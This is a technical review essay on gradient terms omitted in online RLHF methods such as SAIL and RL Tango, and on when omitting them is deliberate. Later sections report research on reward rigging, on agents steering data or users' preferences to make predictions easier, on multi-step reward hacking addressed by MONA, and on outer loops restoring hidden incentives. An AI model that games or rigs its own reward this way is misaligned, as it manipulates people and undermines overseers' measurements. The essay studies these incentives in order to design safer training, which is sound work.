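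Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse. However, Cooper scored only half a point higher than the checker alone, and Hong and colleagues did not test a version that includes the omitted terms.

*RL Tango* (2025) trains both models, a generator and a verifier, by reinforcement learning. The generator solves a problem in steps, and the verifier writes a judgement of each step followed by a verdict on the whole solution. The generator's reward combines the correctness of its answer with the verifier's step judgements. The verifier's reward depends on whether its verdict is correct and whether its output follows the required format. After 40 warm-up steps for the verifier, training repeats a cycle of three generator updates and one verifier update.

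Each update uses the score function of the model being trained, so it accounts for that model's random sampling. The generator's update also accounts for how the current verifier's output varies between solutions, because that output is part of the reward. It omits how those solutions would change the verifier's later training. The verifier's update omits how the verifier's judgements would change the generator, and therefore the solutions the verifier has to judge.

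Because of this second omission, the step judgements receive no direct training signal. They are meant to improve the generator, but the verifier's reward does not measure whether they do. The verifier learns to judge steps only insofar as this helps it reach the right verdict.

The generator also determines the proportion of correct and incorrect solutions in the verifier's training data. Early in training, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier learned to reject everything. To correct this, *RL Tango* weights correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one. These weights change as the generator improves, but each update treats them as constants.

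With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the method averaged 46.1% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for ordinary GRPO. Both runs had 200 generator updates, so the comparison doesn't count the compute used to run and train the verifier. Training both models also worked best in a smaller test on joining the last letters of words. With the verifier frozen, the generator did worse than ordinary GRPO, and with the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. This test, like Cooper's, compares alternating updates with frozen models, not with the full gradient.

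### From two levels to one

*SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) restores the missing term for preference training. It starts from PARL's bilevel problem but eliminates the inner level, which avoids the inverse Hessian in PARL's hypergradient.

Like DPO, SAIL writes the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Let y_w be the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, and define

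F_θ = log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The two-level problem becomes a search for the policy parameters θ that maximise the average of F_θ over pairs sampled from π_θ. Every policy is exactly optimal for the reward it implies, so no inner loop has to converge. The search covers only rewards whose optimal policies the network can represent.

DPO averages F_θ over a fixed dataset. In SAIL, θ affects the pairs as well as their scores, so differentiating the average gives two terms.

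T2 = average of ∇F_θ

T1 = average of F_θ · (∇log π_θ(y_w | x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l | x))

T2, the direct term, is the ordinary DPO gradient. T1, the indirect term, comes from sampling the responses and is written with the score function. The printed formula for T1 repeats the winner's score function and leaves out the loser's.

The policy can also supply the labels. Its implied rewards predict that y_w beats y_l with probability exp(F_θ), so the program can draw a winner with that probability instead of asking a person. The labels then depend on θ too, which adds

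T3 = λ · average of F_θ · ∇F_θ,

where λ is the share of labels from the policy and the average is over those labels.

In the two-response example, let θ be the policy's log-odds of A and β = 1, so the policy's implied reward gap is also θ. Suppose people prefer A 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for true qualities of 1 and 0. The program draws two responses independently, and a pair of identical responses always has F_θ = −log 2. The table gives the three terms at two values of θ.

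| Policy | Source of labels | T2 | T1 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5, prefers A | People | 0.051 | −0.010 | 0 |
| θ = 0.5, prefers A | The policy | 0 | −0.003 | 0.055 |
| θ = −0.5, prefers B | The policy | 0 | 0.003 | −0.055 |

With human labels, T2 moves the policy towards the correct reward gap of 1. T1 moves it towards an even split, which yields more pairs in which the two responses differ. The labels for these pairs are easier to predict than a coin flip.

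When the policy labels the responses itself, its T2 is zero for every θ and every pair of responses, because F_θ is then the log-probability of the sampled label. The gradient of that log-probability averages to zero when the labels are sampled from the same model. Self-labelled pairs therefore add only noise to the ordinary DPO gradient.

The remaining term, T3, is the gradient of the negative entropy of the labels. It strengthens the policy's existing preference, so at θ = −0.5 it pushes the policy further towards the worse response. The policy's own labels contain no new information about quality, so any correction has to come from the rest of the data.

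### SAIL's designs and results

Ding and colleagues test three designs that mix new data into ordinary DPO training. The letters in each design's name give the sources of the prompts, responses and preferences, in order, with D for dataset, P for policy and R for a separate reward model. DDP relabels the dataset's pairs with the policy's preferences and adds T3. DPP has the policy generate and label new responses, which adds T1 and T3. DPR also has the policy generate new responses but labels them with a reward model, so it adds only T1.

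Each design has two settings, the share of new data and a coefficient on the added gradient. Ding and colleagues tried a range of values for both with Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 10,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared each trained model's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The table shows the best result for each design.

| Design | Share of new data | Coefficient | Win-rate gain over DPO | Extra training time |
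|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 points | 12% |
| DPP | 0.3 | 0.2 | 11.6 points | 86% |
| DPR | 0.3 | 0.3 | 11.4 points | 189% |

DPP became unstable and performed worse when the share of new data exceeded 0.3 or the coefficient exceeded 0.4. The reinforcing effect of T3 may have contributed, since a larger coefficient gives more weight to the policy's existing preferences.

They then used the chosen settings to train larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated quality ratings. These are the results for Llama-3 8B. The reward margin is the average gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected responses in held-out data. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 Turbo scores out of 10.

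| Method | Reward margin | Reward-model score | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 1,434 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 3.32 | 1,685 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| DDP | 4.30 | 1,675 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| DPP | 3.44 | 2,051 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| DPR | 3.13 | 2,587 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

DDP produced by far the largest margin but a lower win rate than DPO. This is expected when T3 is applied to the dataset's own pairs, because T3 widens the gaps between responses without adding information about which is better. DPR's high reward-model score is also expected, because the same kind of reward model labelled its training data.

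The gains were less consistent on Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. All three designs raised the win rate from 34.2% with DPO to between 40.9% and 46.7%, but only DPP beat DPO on MT-Bench, 8.55 to 8.44.

### Online data and the added gradient

DPP and DPR differ from DPO both in training on fresh responses and in adding gradient terms. Training on the same fresh responses with the coefficient on those terms set to zero would separate the two effects. Ding and colleagues vary the share of new data and the coefficient in their sweep, but they report no result for this case, and every best setting has both above zero. Iterative DPO, which alternates between generating pairs and training on them, would have been close to this control, but they leave it out as a main baseline because of the resources it requires.

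The control matters most for DPR. Its reward model supplies new information about fresh responses, which could account for the whole gain even without T1. More online data generally improved DPR, which is consistent with this. In DPP, the policy supplies the labels, so if the program samples them from the policy's preference probabilities, the fresh pairs contribute nothing to the average DPO gradient. The improvement must then come from the added terms or from side effects such as extra noise and less training on the original pairs, but the sweep does not show which.

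The code in the paper's appendix also computes T1 incorrectly. T1 multiplies each response's score function by F_θ, which is negative. The code first divides F_θ by the response's log-probability, which is also negative, so the result has the wrong sign. For a response with a log-probability of −100, it is also 100 times too small. The code computes T3 correctly. If the experiments used this code, neither DPP nor DPR tested the correct T1, and DPR's gain is even more likely to come from its data.

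### Does SAIL converge?

Even after the inner problem is eliminated, the remaining objective can be hard to optimise. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, study when this objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Gradient ascent on such an objective quickly approaches its single maximum.

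Their analysis covers log-linear policies, in which each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features with length at most 1. This corresponds to training only a network's last layer. They state that the objective is strongly concave if the weights stay within a distance B of their starting values and βB is below about 0.174. With β = 0.1, B could be up to about 1.74. This condition is sufficient, so the objective could still be strongly concave at larger distances.

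The two-response example contradicts this result. Its policy is log-linear if response A has a feature of 0.5 and response B has a feature of −0.5. Suppose β = 0.1, training starts from θ = 0, and θ can range from −1 to 1, so βB = 0.1. With the same human preferences as before, the second derivative of the objective at θ = −1 is +0.010, so the objective curves upwards there.

The proof by Wu and colleagues contains a sign error. The second derivative of the objective includes the Hessian of the log-probabilities multiplied by F_θ. In their proof sketch, they correctly say that this term works against concavity, but in the full proof they treat it as supporting concavity. With the sign corrected, their bound does not guarantee strong concavity at any distance, so the threshold of 0.174 no longer follows.

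The paper's remedy, SAIL-RevKL, subtracts γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) from the objective. This direction of the divergence is called reverse in the paper, and k3 penalises the same direction when a program differentiates it in the loss. For a log-linear policy, the penalty's curvature is the covariance of the features under the policy, so a large enough γ makes the whole objective concave. In the example at θ = −1, the penalty contributes a curvature of 0.197γ, so any γ above about 0.05 is enough at that point.

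The remedy therefore still works after the correction, but the general guarantee needs a stronger penalty than the paper states. Redoing the bound with the right sign gives the sufficient condition γ > 2(2βB + e^(2βB)), whose right-hand side is always more than 2. The penalty also moves the maximum, since it favours policies near the reference. If the original maximum lies inside the allowed range, Wu and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the original objective by γ² times a factor that depends on the curvature.

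Under strong concavity, they derive that of order ε⁻¹ log(1/ε) samples are enough to get within ε of the best penalised value. For general smooth policies without the penalty, an appendix gives the weaker result that about ε⁻² samples bring the average squared gradient below ε. This result does not rely on the faulty concavity proof, but the policy could still end up at a poor local optimum.

Both rates assume that the estimated gradient is correct on average. But the printed algorithm samples a batch of pairs and differentiates the loss on them, which gives T2 but not T1. In the two-response example with β = 1 and no penalty, T2 is zero at θ = 1, so this algorithm would stop there even though the full objective still has a slope of −0.020. The convergence theorem applies to an algorithm that includes the score-function term.

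Wu and colleagues tested the penalty on the same two language datasets, with GPT-4 again comparing the models' responses with the preferred ones.

| Model and dataset | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, helpfulness and harmlessness | 26% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, UltraFeedback | 11% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3 8B, UltraFeedback | 22% | 23% | 34% |

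SAIL without the penalty beat DPO by 1 to 4 points, far less than the gains Ding and colleagues found with DPP and DPR. If the code follows the printed algorithm, this version also lacks T1, so the small gap is closer to measuring the effect of online data alone. The paper does not specify which of the three designs it used.

Win rates alone can mislead because ties were common. On Phi-3, SAIL tied 60% of comparisons and lost 25%, while SAIL-RevKL tied 40% and lost 30%. The penalty doubled the wins but also increased the losses and slightly lowered the average score that GPT-4 gave.

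These runs fine-tuned small adapters throughout the network, so the log-linear theory does not cover them. In separate runs that trained only the last layer, Llama-3 won 5% of comparisons when trained with SAIL and 13% when trained with the penalty at γ = 0.1. The values of γ in these runs, between 0.001 and 0.1, are far below the corrected sufficient condition. The penalty may have helped simply by keeping the policy near a good starting point, as KL penalties do in ordinary RLHF.

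On four simulated robot tasks, SAIL-RevKL also had higher average returns than SAIL. The gap ranged from 0.09 to 0.87 standard deviations across random seeds, so on one task it was negligible.

### Ranking more than two responses

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends SAIL from pairs to ranked lists. The policy generates K responses and a frozen reward model ranks them. The Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry, treats the ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response from the full list, then of the best of those remaining, and so on, each with softmax probabilities. With K = 2, the loss is the same as in SAIL.

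Longer lists give the reward model more chances to make mistakes, so the method allows for errors in the ranking. An imagined adversary may move a fraction ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other. The resulting loss is

(1 − ρ) · loss on the observed ranking + ρ · loss on the worst ranking.

There are K! possible rankings, but the worst one always lists the responses from the lowest implied reward to the highest, so the program can find it by sorting. Sorting therefore selects the ranking that maximises the same loss the developer differentiates. By Danskin's theorem, the program can hold this ranking fixed and still get the correct gradient, except at ties.

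The paper's gradient includes the score-function term because holding the sampled list fixed would be incorrect. This term multiplies the robust loss by the sum of the score functions of all K responses, and is the listwise version of T1.

For log-linear policies, Wu, Qian and colleagues prove that the online objective is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough quadratic term would make it convex. (They minimise a loss, so convexity here corresponds to concavity in SAIL.) They guarantee reaching an approximately stationary point with a number of samples that grows as ε⁻². Unlike the earlier strong-concavity result, this guarantee does not extend to the global optimum.

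The table covers two Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback prompts. It shows how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred response, with the best tested ρ for each model and list length.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.9% | 24.6% |
| Pairs, ρ = 0 (SAIL) | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| Pairs, best ρ | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| Lists of four, ρ = 0 | 5.9% | 23.8% |
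| Lists of four, best ρ | 10.5% | 28.9% |

Longer lists alone did not help. Most of the gain came from allowing for ranking errors, which also improved training on pairs. Using lists of four in addition added about a point or less. The best ρ was 0.02 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one, and other values sometimes gave little or no gain over SAIL. No experiment removed the score-function term, so its contribution is again unmeasured.

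## Leaving the indirect term out on purpose

Omitting the indirect term gives the wrong gradient for the stated objective. But that objective may differ from what the developer wants, and following its exact gradient can then make the result worse.

When the data depend on φ, the indirect term favours changes in φ that make the data easier to score well on. This can raise the objective without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a reward model's likelihood is supposed to measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, but it also rises when the policy produces pairs that are easy to judge. A developer who wants only better predictions can therefore leave the term out by holding the sampled responses fixed, which is a choice of objective rather than an error.

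The first premise follows from the chain rule. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits the effect of a new model on its loss into learning, which is better performance on the current data, and steering, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. The second premise depends on the objective. If the developer is maximising the true quality of the policy's responses, changing those responses is the whole aim, and dropping the indirect term leaves no gradient.

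### Pairs that are easy to predict

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C. A and C are equally good, so annotators split evenly between them, but 90% prefer either one to B. The reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and training uses SAIL's objective, in which the policy's log-probabilities define the reward.

When the reward gap between the good responses and B is log 9, about 2.20, the reward model predicts every comparison correctly. At this gap, the direct term is zero whichever pairs the policy samples, and the policy picks B 5% of the time.

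The sampling term, T1 in SAIL, is not zero. When A is compared with C, or a response with itself, either side is equally likely to be preferred, so the average loss is 0.693. Comparing B with a good response has an average loss of 0.325. Producing B more often creates more of these low-loss pairs, so the sampling term shrinks the reward gap, with a slope of −0.033. Training with the full gradient from the reference policy settles at a gap of 0.94.

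| | Direct term only | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that A beats B (people: 90%) | 90% | 72% |
| Policy picks B | 5% | 16% |
| Average loss on the policy's own pairs | 0.656 | 0.619 |

The full gradient lowers the loss, as it should, but it triples the share of bad responses and makes the reward less accurate. The loss would fall further, to 0.582, if the policy never picked C and picked B a quarter of the time. Dropping C would help lower the loss even though C is as good as A, because nobody can predict which of the two will be preferred.

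Ding and colleagues interpret the same term differently. They write that it encourages diverse samples and efficient exploration, because their objective is highest when the two responses differ greatly in implied reward. They also argue that ignoring the reward's effect on the responses causes a distribution shift and worsens alignment.

Their interpretation holds for diversity when the reward model is well calibrated. A pair of different responses then never has a higher average loss than a pair of identical ones, so the sampling term does not penalise variety. In the example, the term makes the policy more varied by bringing back B, which could be useful if the developer had too few comparisons involving B.

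Exploration should also expose the reward model's mistakes, but the sampling term can hide them. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores C as low as B, so the policy picks A 82% of the time and B and C 9% each. The model gives A a high probability of beating C, but people choose C half the time, so comparisons between A and C have an average loss of 1.20, worse than a coin flip. The direct term raises C's score (slope 0.066). The sampling term lowers it (slope −0.072), because producing C less often avoids the comparisons that the model predicts badly. The full gradient therefore slightly lowers the score of a response that is already underrated.

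### Stable and optimal models

Alternating training leaves out the indirect term but still collects new responses, so it differs from training with the full gradient mainly in where it stops.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) analyses this difference for models whose predictions influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data its own deployment produces, with those data held fixed. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce. Repeated retraining uses only the direct term, so it can settle only at a stable model, while gradient descent with both terms searches for an optimal one.

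Their example is a biased coin with a feature x that is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads at x = 1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
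|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.25, 0.2625 and so on, approaching the stable value, where the model's predictions are accurate. The optimal model overstates the coin's bias, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error by 0.018 on the old data, and steering, the resulting change in the coin, then lowers it by 0.027.

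Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data depend weakly enough on the model. They also prove that any stable model is within 2Lε/γ of any optimal one. Here ε limits how far the data shift per unit change in the parameters, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Leaving out the indirect term therefore makes little difference when the data barely depend on the model.

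If the data react strongly to the predictions, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time, with a squared error of 1. Always predicting 1/2 would reduce the error to 0.25.

Retraining can converge to a stable model that is far from optimal, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. They develop methods for minimising the full objective directly. In the coin example with μ = 0, ε = 0.75 and θ between −0.5 and 0.5, retraining converges to θ = 0, where the error is 0.25, the highest of any allowed model. At θ = 0.5, the error is 0.125.

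Whether the lower error is an improvement depends on what the coin represents. If x marks two groups of borrowers and heads means default, the model with θ = 0 leaves both groups with a 50% default rate. The model with θ = 0.5 predicts certain default for one group and drives its default rate to 87.5%, while the other group's falls to 12.5%. Similarly, *Performative Power* (2022) notes that a firm minimising its loss after deployment can steer people towards more predictable behaviour.

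In a recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) instead consider the optimal model typically more desirable because it has the lowest loss. They are right if the loss, measured after the data have reacted to the model, captures everything the developer cares about. They also explain why an optimal model is harder to find and verify than a stable one. A developer can check stability by retraining on the current data and seeing whether the model changes, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

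### Honest forecasts

The optimal coin model reports a 90% chance when the true chance is 80%, which would be a serious fault in a system people consult for forecasts. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score if it cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find that when forecasts can affect the outcome, those with the best expected score are generally inaccurate.

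Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that a stop-gradient on the outcome probabilities restores honesty. If f(p) is the probability of an event after the system has forecast p, the only stable forecasts are the self-consistent ones, where f(p) = p. They prefer such a system because its forecasts reflect what it expects to happen, which gives people better information, and because it does not choose among self-consistent forecasts by score. They still consider it safer to ask only about events that the forecast cannot influence, since one of several self-consistent forecasts could lead to a bad outcome.

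The choice of gradient estimator can determine whether training moves towards a fixed point, where f(p) = p, or towards the optimal forecast. Differentiating the score of an observed outcome treats that outcome as fixed, so training moves towards the fixed point. A score-function estimator for randomly sampled forecasts also includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, which moves training towards the optimal forecast instead. A developer who switches estimators to reduce noise, or to handle a non-differentiable score, may change the objective without noticing.

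### A policy that influences its own reward

Alternating training also omits an indirect term from the policy update. With that term included, the policy would learn to produce responses that, when used to train the reward model, cause it to give higher scores.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that do take this effect into account. It calls a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to end up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

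Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference on a small grid where an agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent learns which career is correct by asking a parent, and until it asks, it gives each career a probability of one half. A "counterfactual" agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked, whatever the agent does, and the researchers treat that answer as correct. They trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action.

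| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own learned reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because the banker's reward counts only once it hears the answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the money, because asking would replace a 50% chance of being a banker with the certainty of being a doctor. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although only the mother's answer is correct. The third process is not riggable, because neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", but the agent can still influence it.

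Fitting a reward model once to comparisons from the reference policy is uninfluenceable in this sense, because the trained policy cannot change those data. But the reward model is then never trained on the policy's newer responses, which is why the frozen reward model in Cooper's experiments failed. Alternating updates with a stop-gradient are a compromise, in which the policy's responses still change the reward model but the policy gets no gradient for changing it in a particular direction. Armstrong and colleagues caution that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

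### Removing only some effects

A developer may want to keep some indirect effects and remove others. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose marking as "delicate" the parts of the environment that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as people's political beliefs. Training then scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have under some default behaviour, but still counts the action's effects through everything else.

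In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part but has no incentive to cause them.

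A stop-gradient on sampled responses similarly blocks the path from the reward parameters through the policy to the data. It is cruder because it also blocks useful effects, such as collecting comparisons where the reward model is uncertain.

*MONA* (2025) applies the idea to multi-step tasks, where an action can raise later rewards by changing the situation. Its training method optimises each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead when the overseer recognises a step's value. But training does not encourage an opaque step that sets up a later exploit, because that step earns no extra approval. The method does not prevent single-step reward hacking, which *MONA* treats as easier to address. The agent may also miss good strategies whose value the overseer does not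 understand.

### Outer loops can restore the incentive

A stop-gradient affects only the gradient that the program computes. Developers also select models by their results, which include the effects omitted from that gradient.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agent learned by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward counted and the agent should have learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and varies their learning rates.

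Without the outer loop, the learners almost always defected. Adding it, with large populations and frequent replacement, often led them to cooperate, although the reward and the inner algorithm were unchanged. The same pattern appeared in a prediction task where the best prediction for each of two targets was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one removed the random variation in the other at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent produced accurate predictions, while the outer loop often favoured learners that sacrificed accuracy to make later targets easier to predict.

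One reason is that the outer loop evaluates learners over a longer period, after their actions have taken effect. Another is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on its previous move and is benefiting from it. This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning that counted only immediate rewards still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

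Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This brought behaviour close to the baseline in both tests. However, with only ten learners and replacement after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

Their third experiment simulated news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations became more likely to return. Over 20 trials, selecting among 20 recommenders by accuracy made accuracy rise faster but also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders were compared at the same accuracy, selection caused more drift only among those that were right more than 60% of the time. Rotating the learners did not help here.

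Farquhar and colleagues repeated the recommendation experiment with 100 random seeds, but had the outer loop score each recommender as if users' preferences had not reacted to the recommendations. This slowed the drift with little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Removing the incentive to change preferences did not stop them from changing as a side effect. They changed somewhat even under random recommendations, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

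Ordinary model selection can act as an outer loop for a reward model. Suppose a developer trains two versions in the three-response example using only the direct term, and one reaches the correct reward gap of 2.20 while the other stops early at 0.94. If the developer compares their losses on pairs from each version's own policy, the version that stopped early has the lower loss (0.619 versus 0.656), because its policy produces more bad responses and therefore more easy pairs. Treutlein and Hudson similarly argue that a hyperparameter search would favour learning algorithms that bypass the stop-gradient if it scored them by their total loss during training.

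Testing both versions on the same pairs reverses the ranking. On comparisons between A and B, the correct reward has an average loss of 0.325 and the unfinished one 0.424. A fixed test set eventually stops resembling what the policies produce, but the developer can refresh it by pooling pairs from all the candidate runs. With many candidates, producing easier pairs does little to lower any one run's loss.
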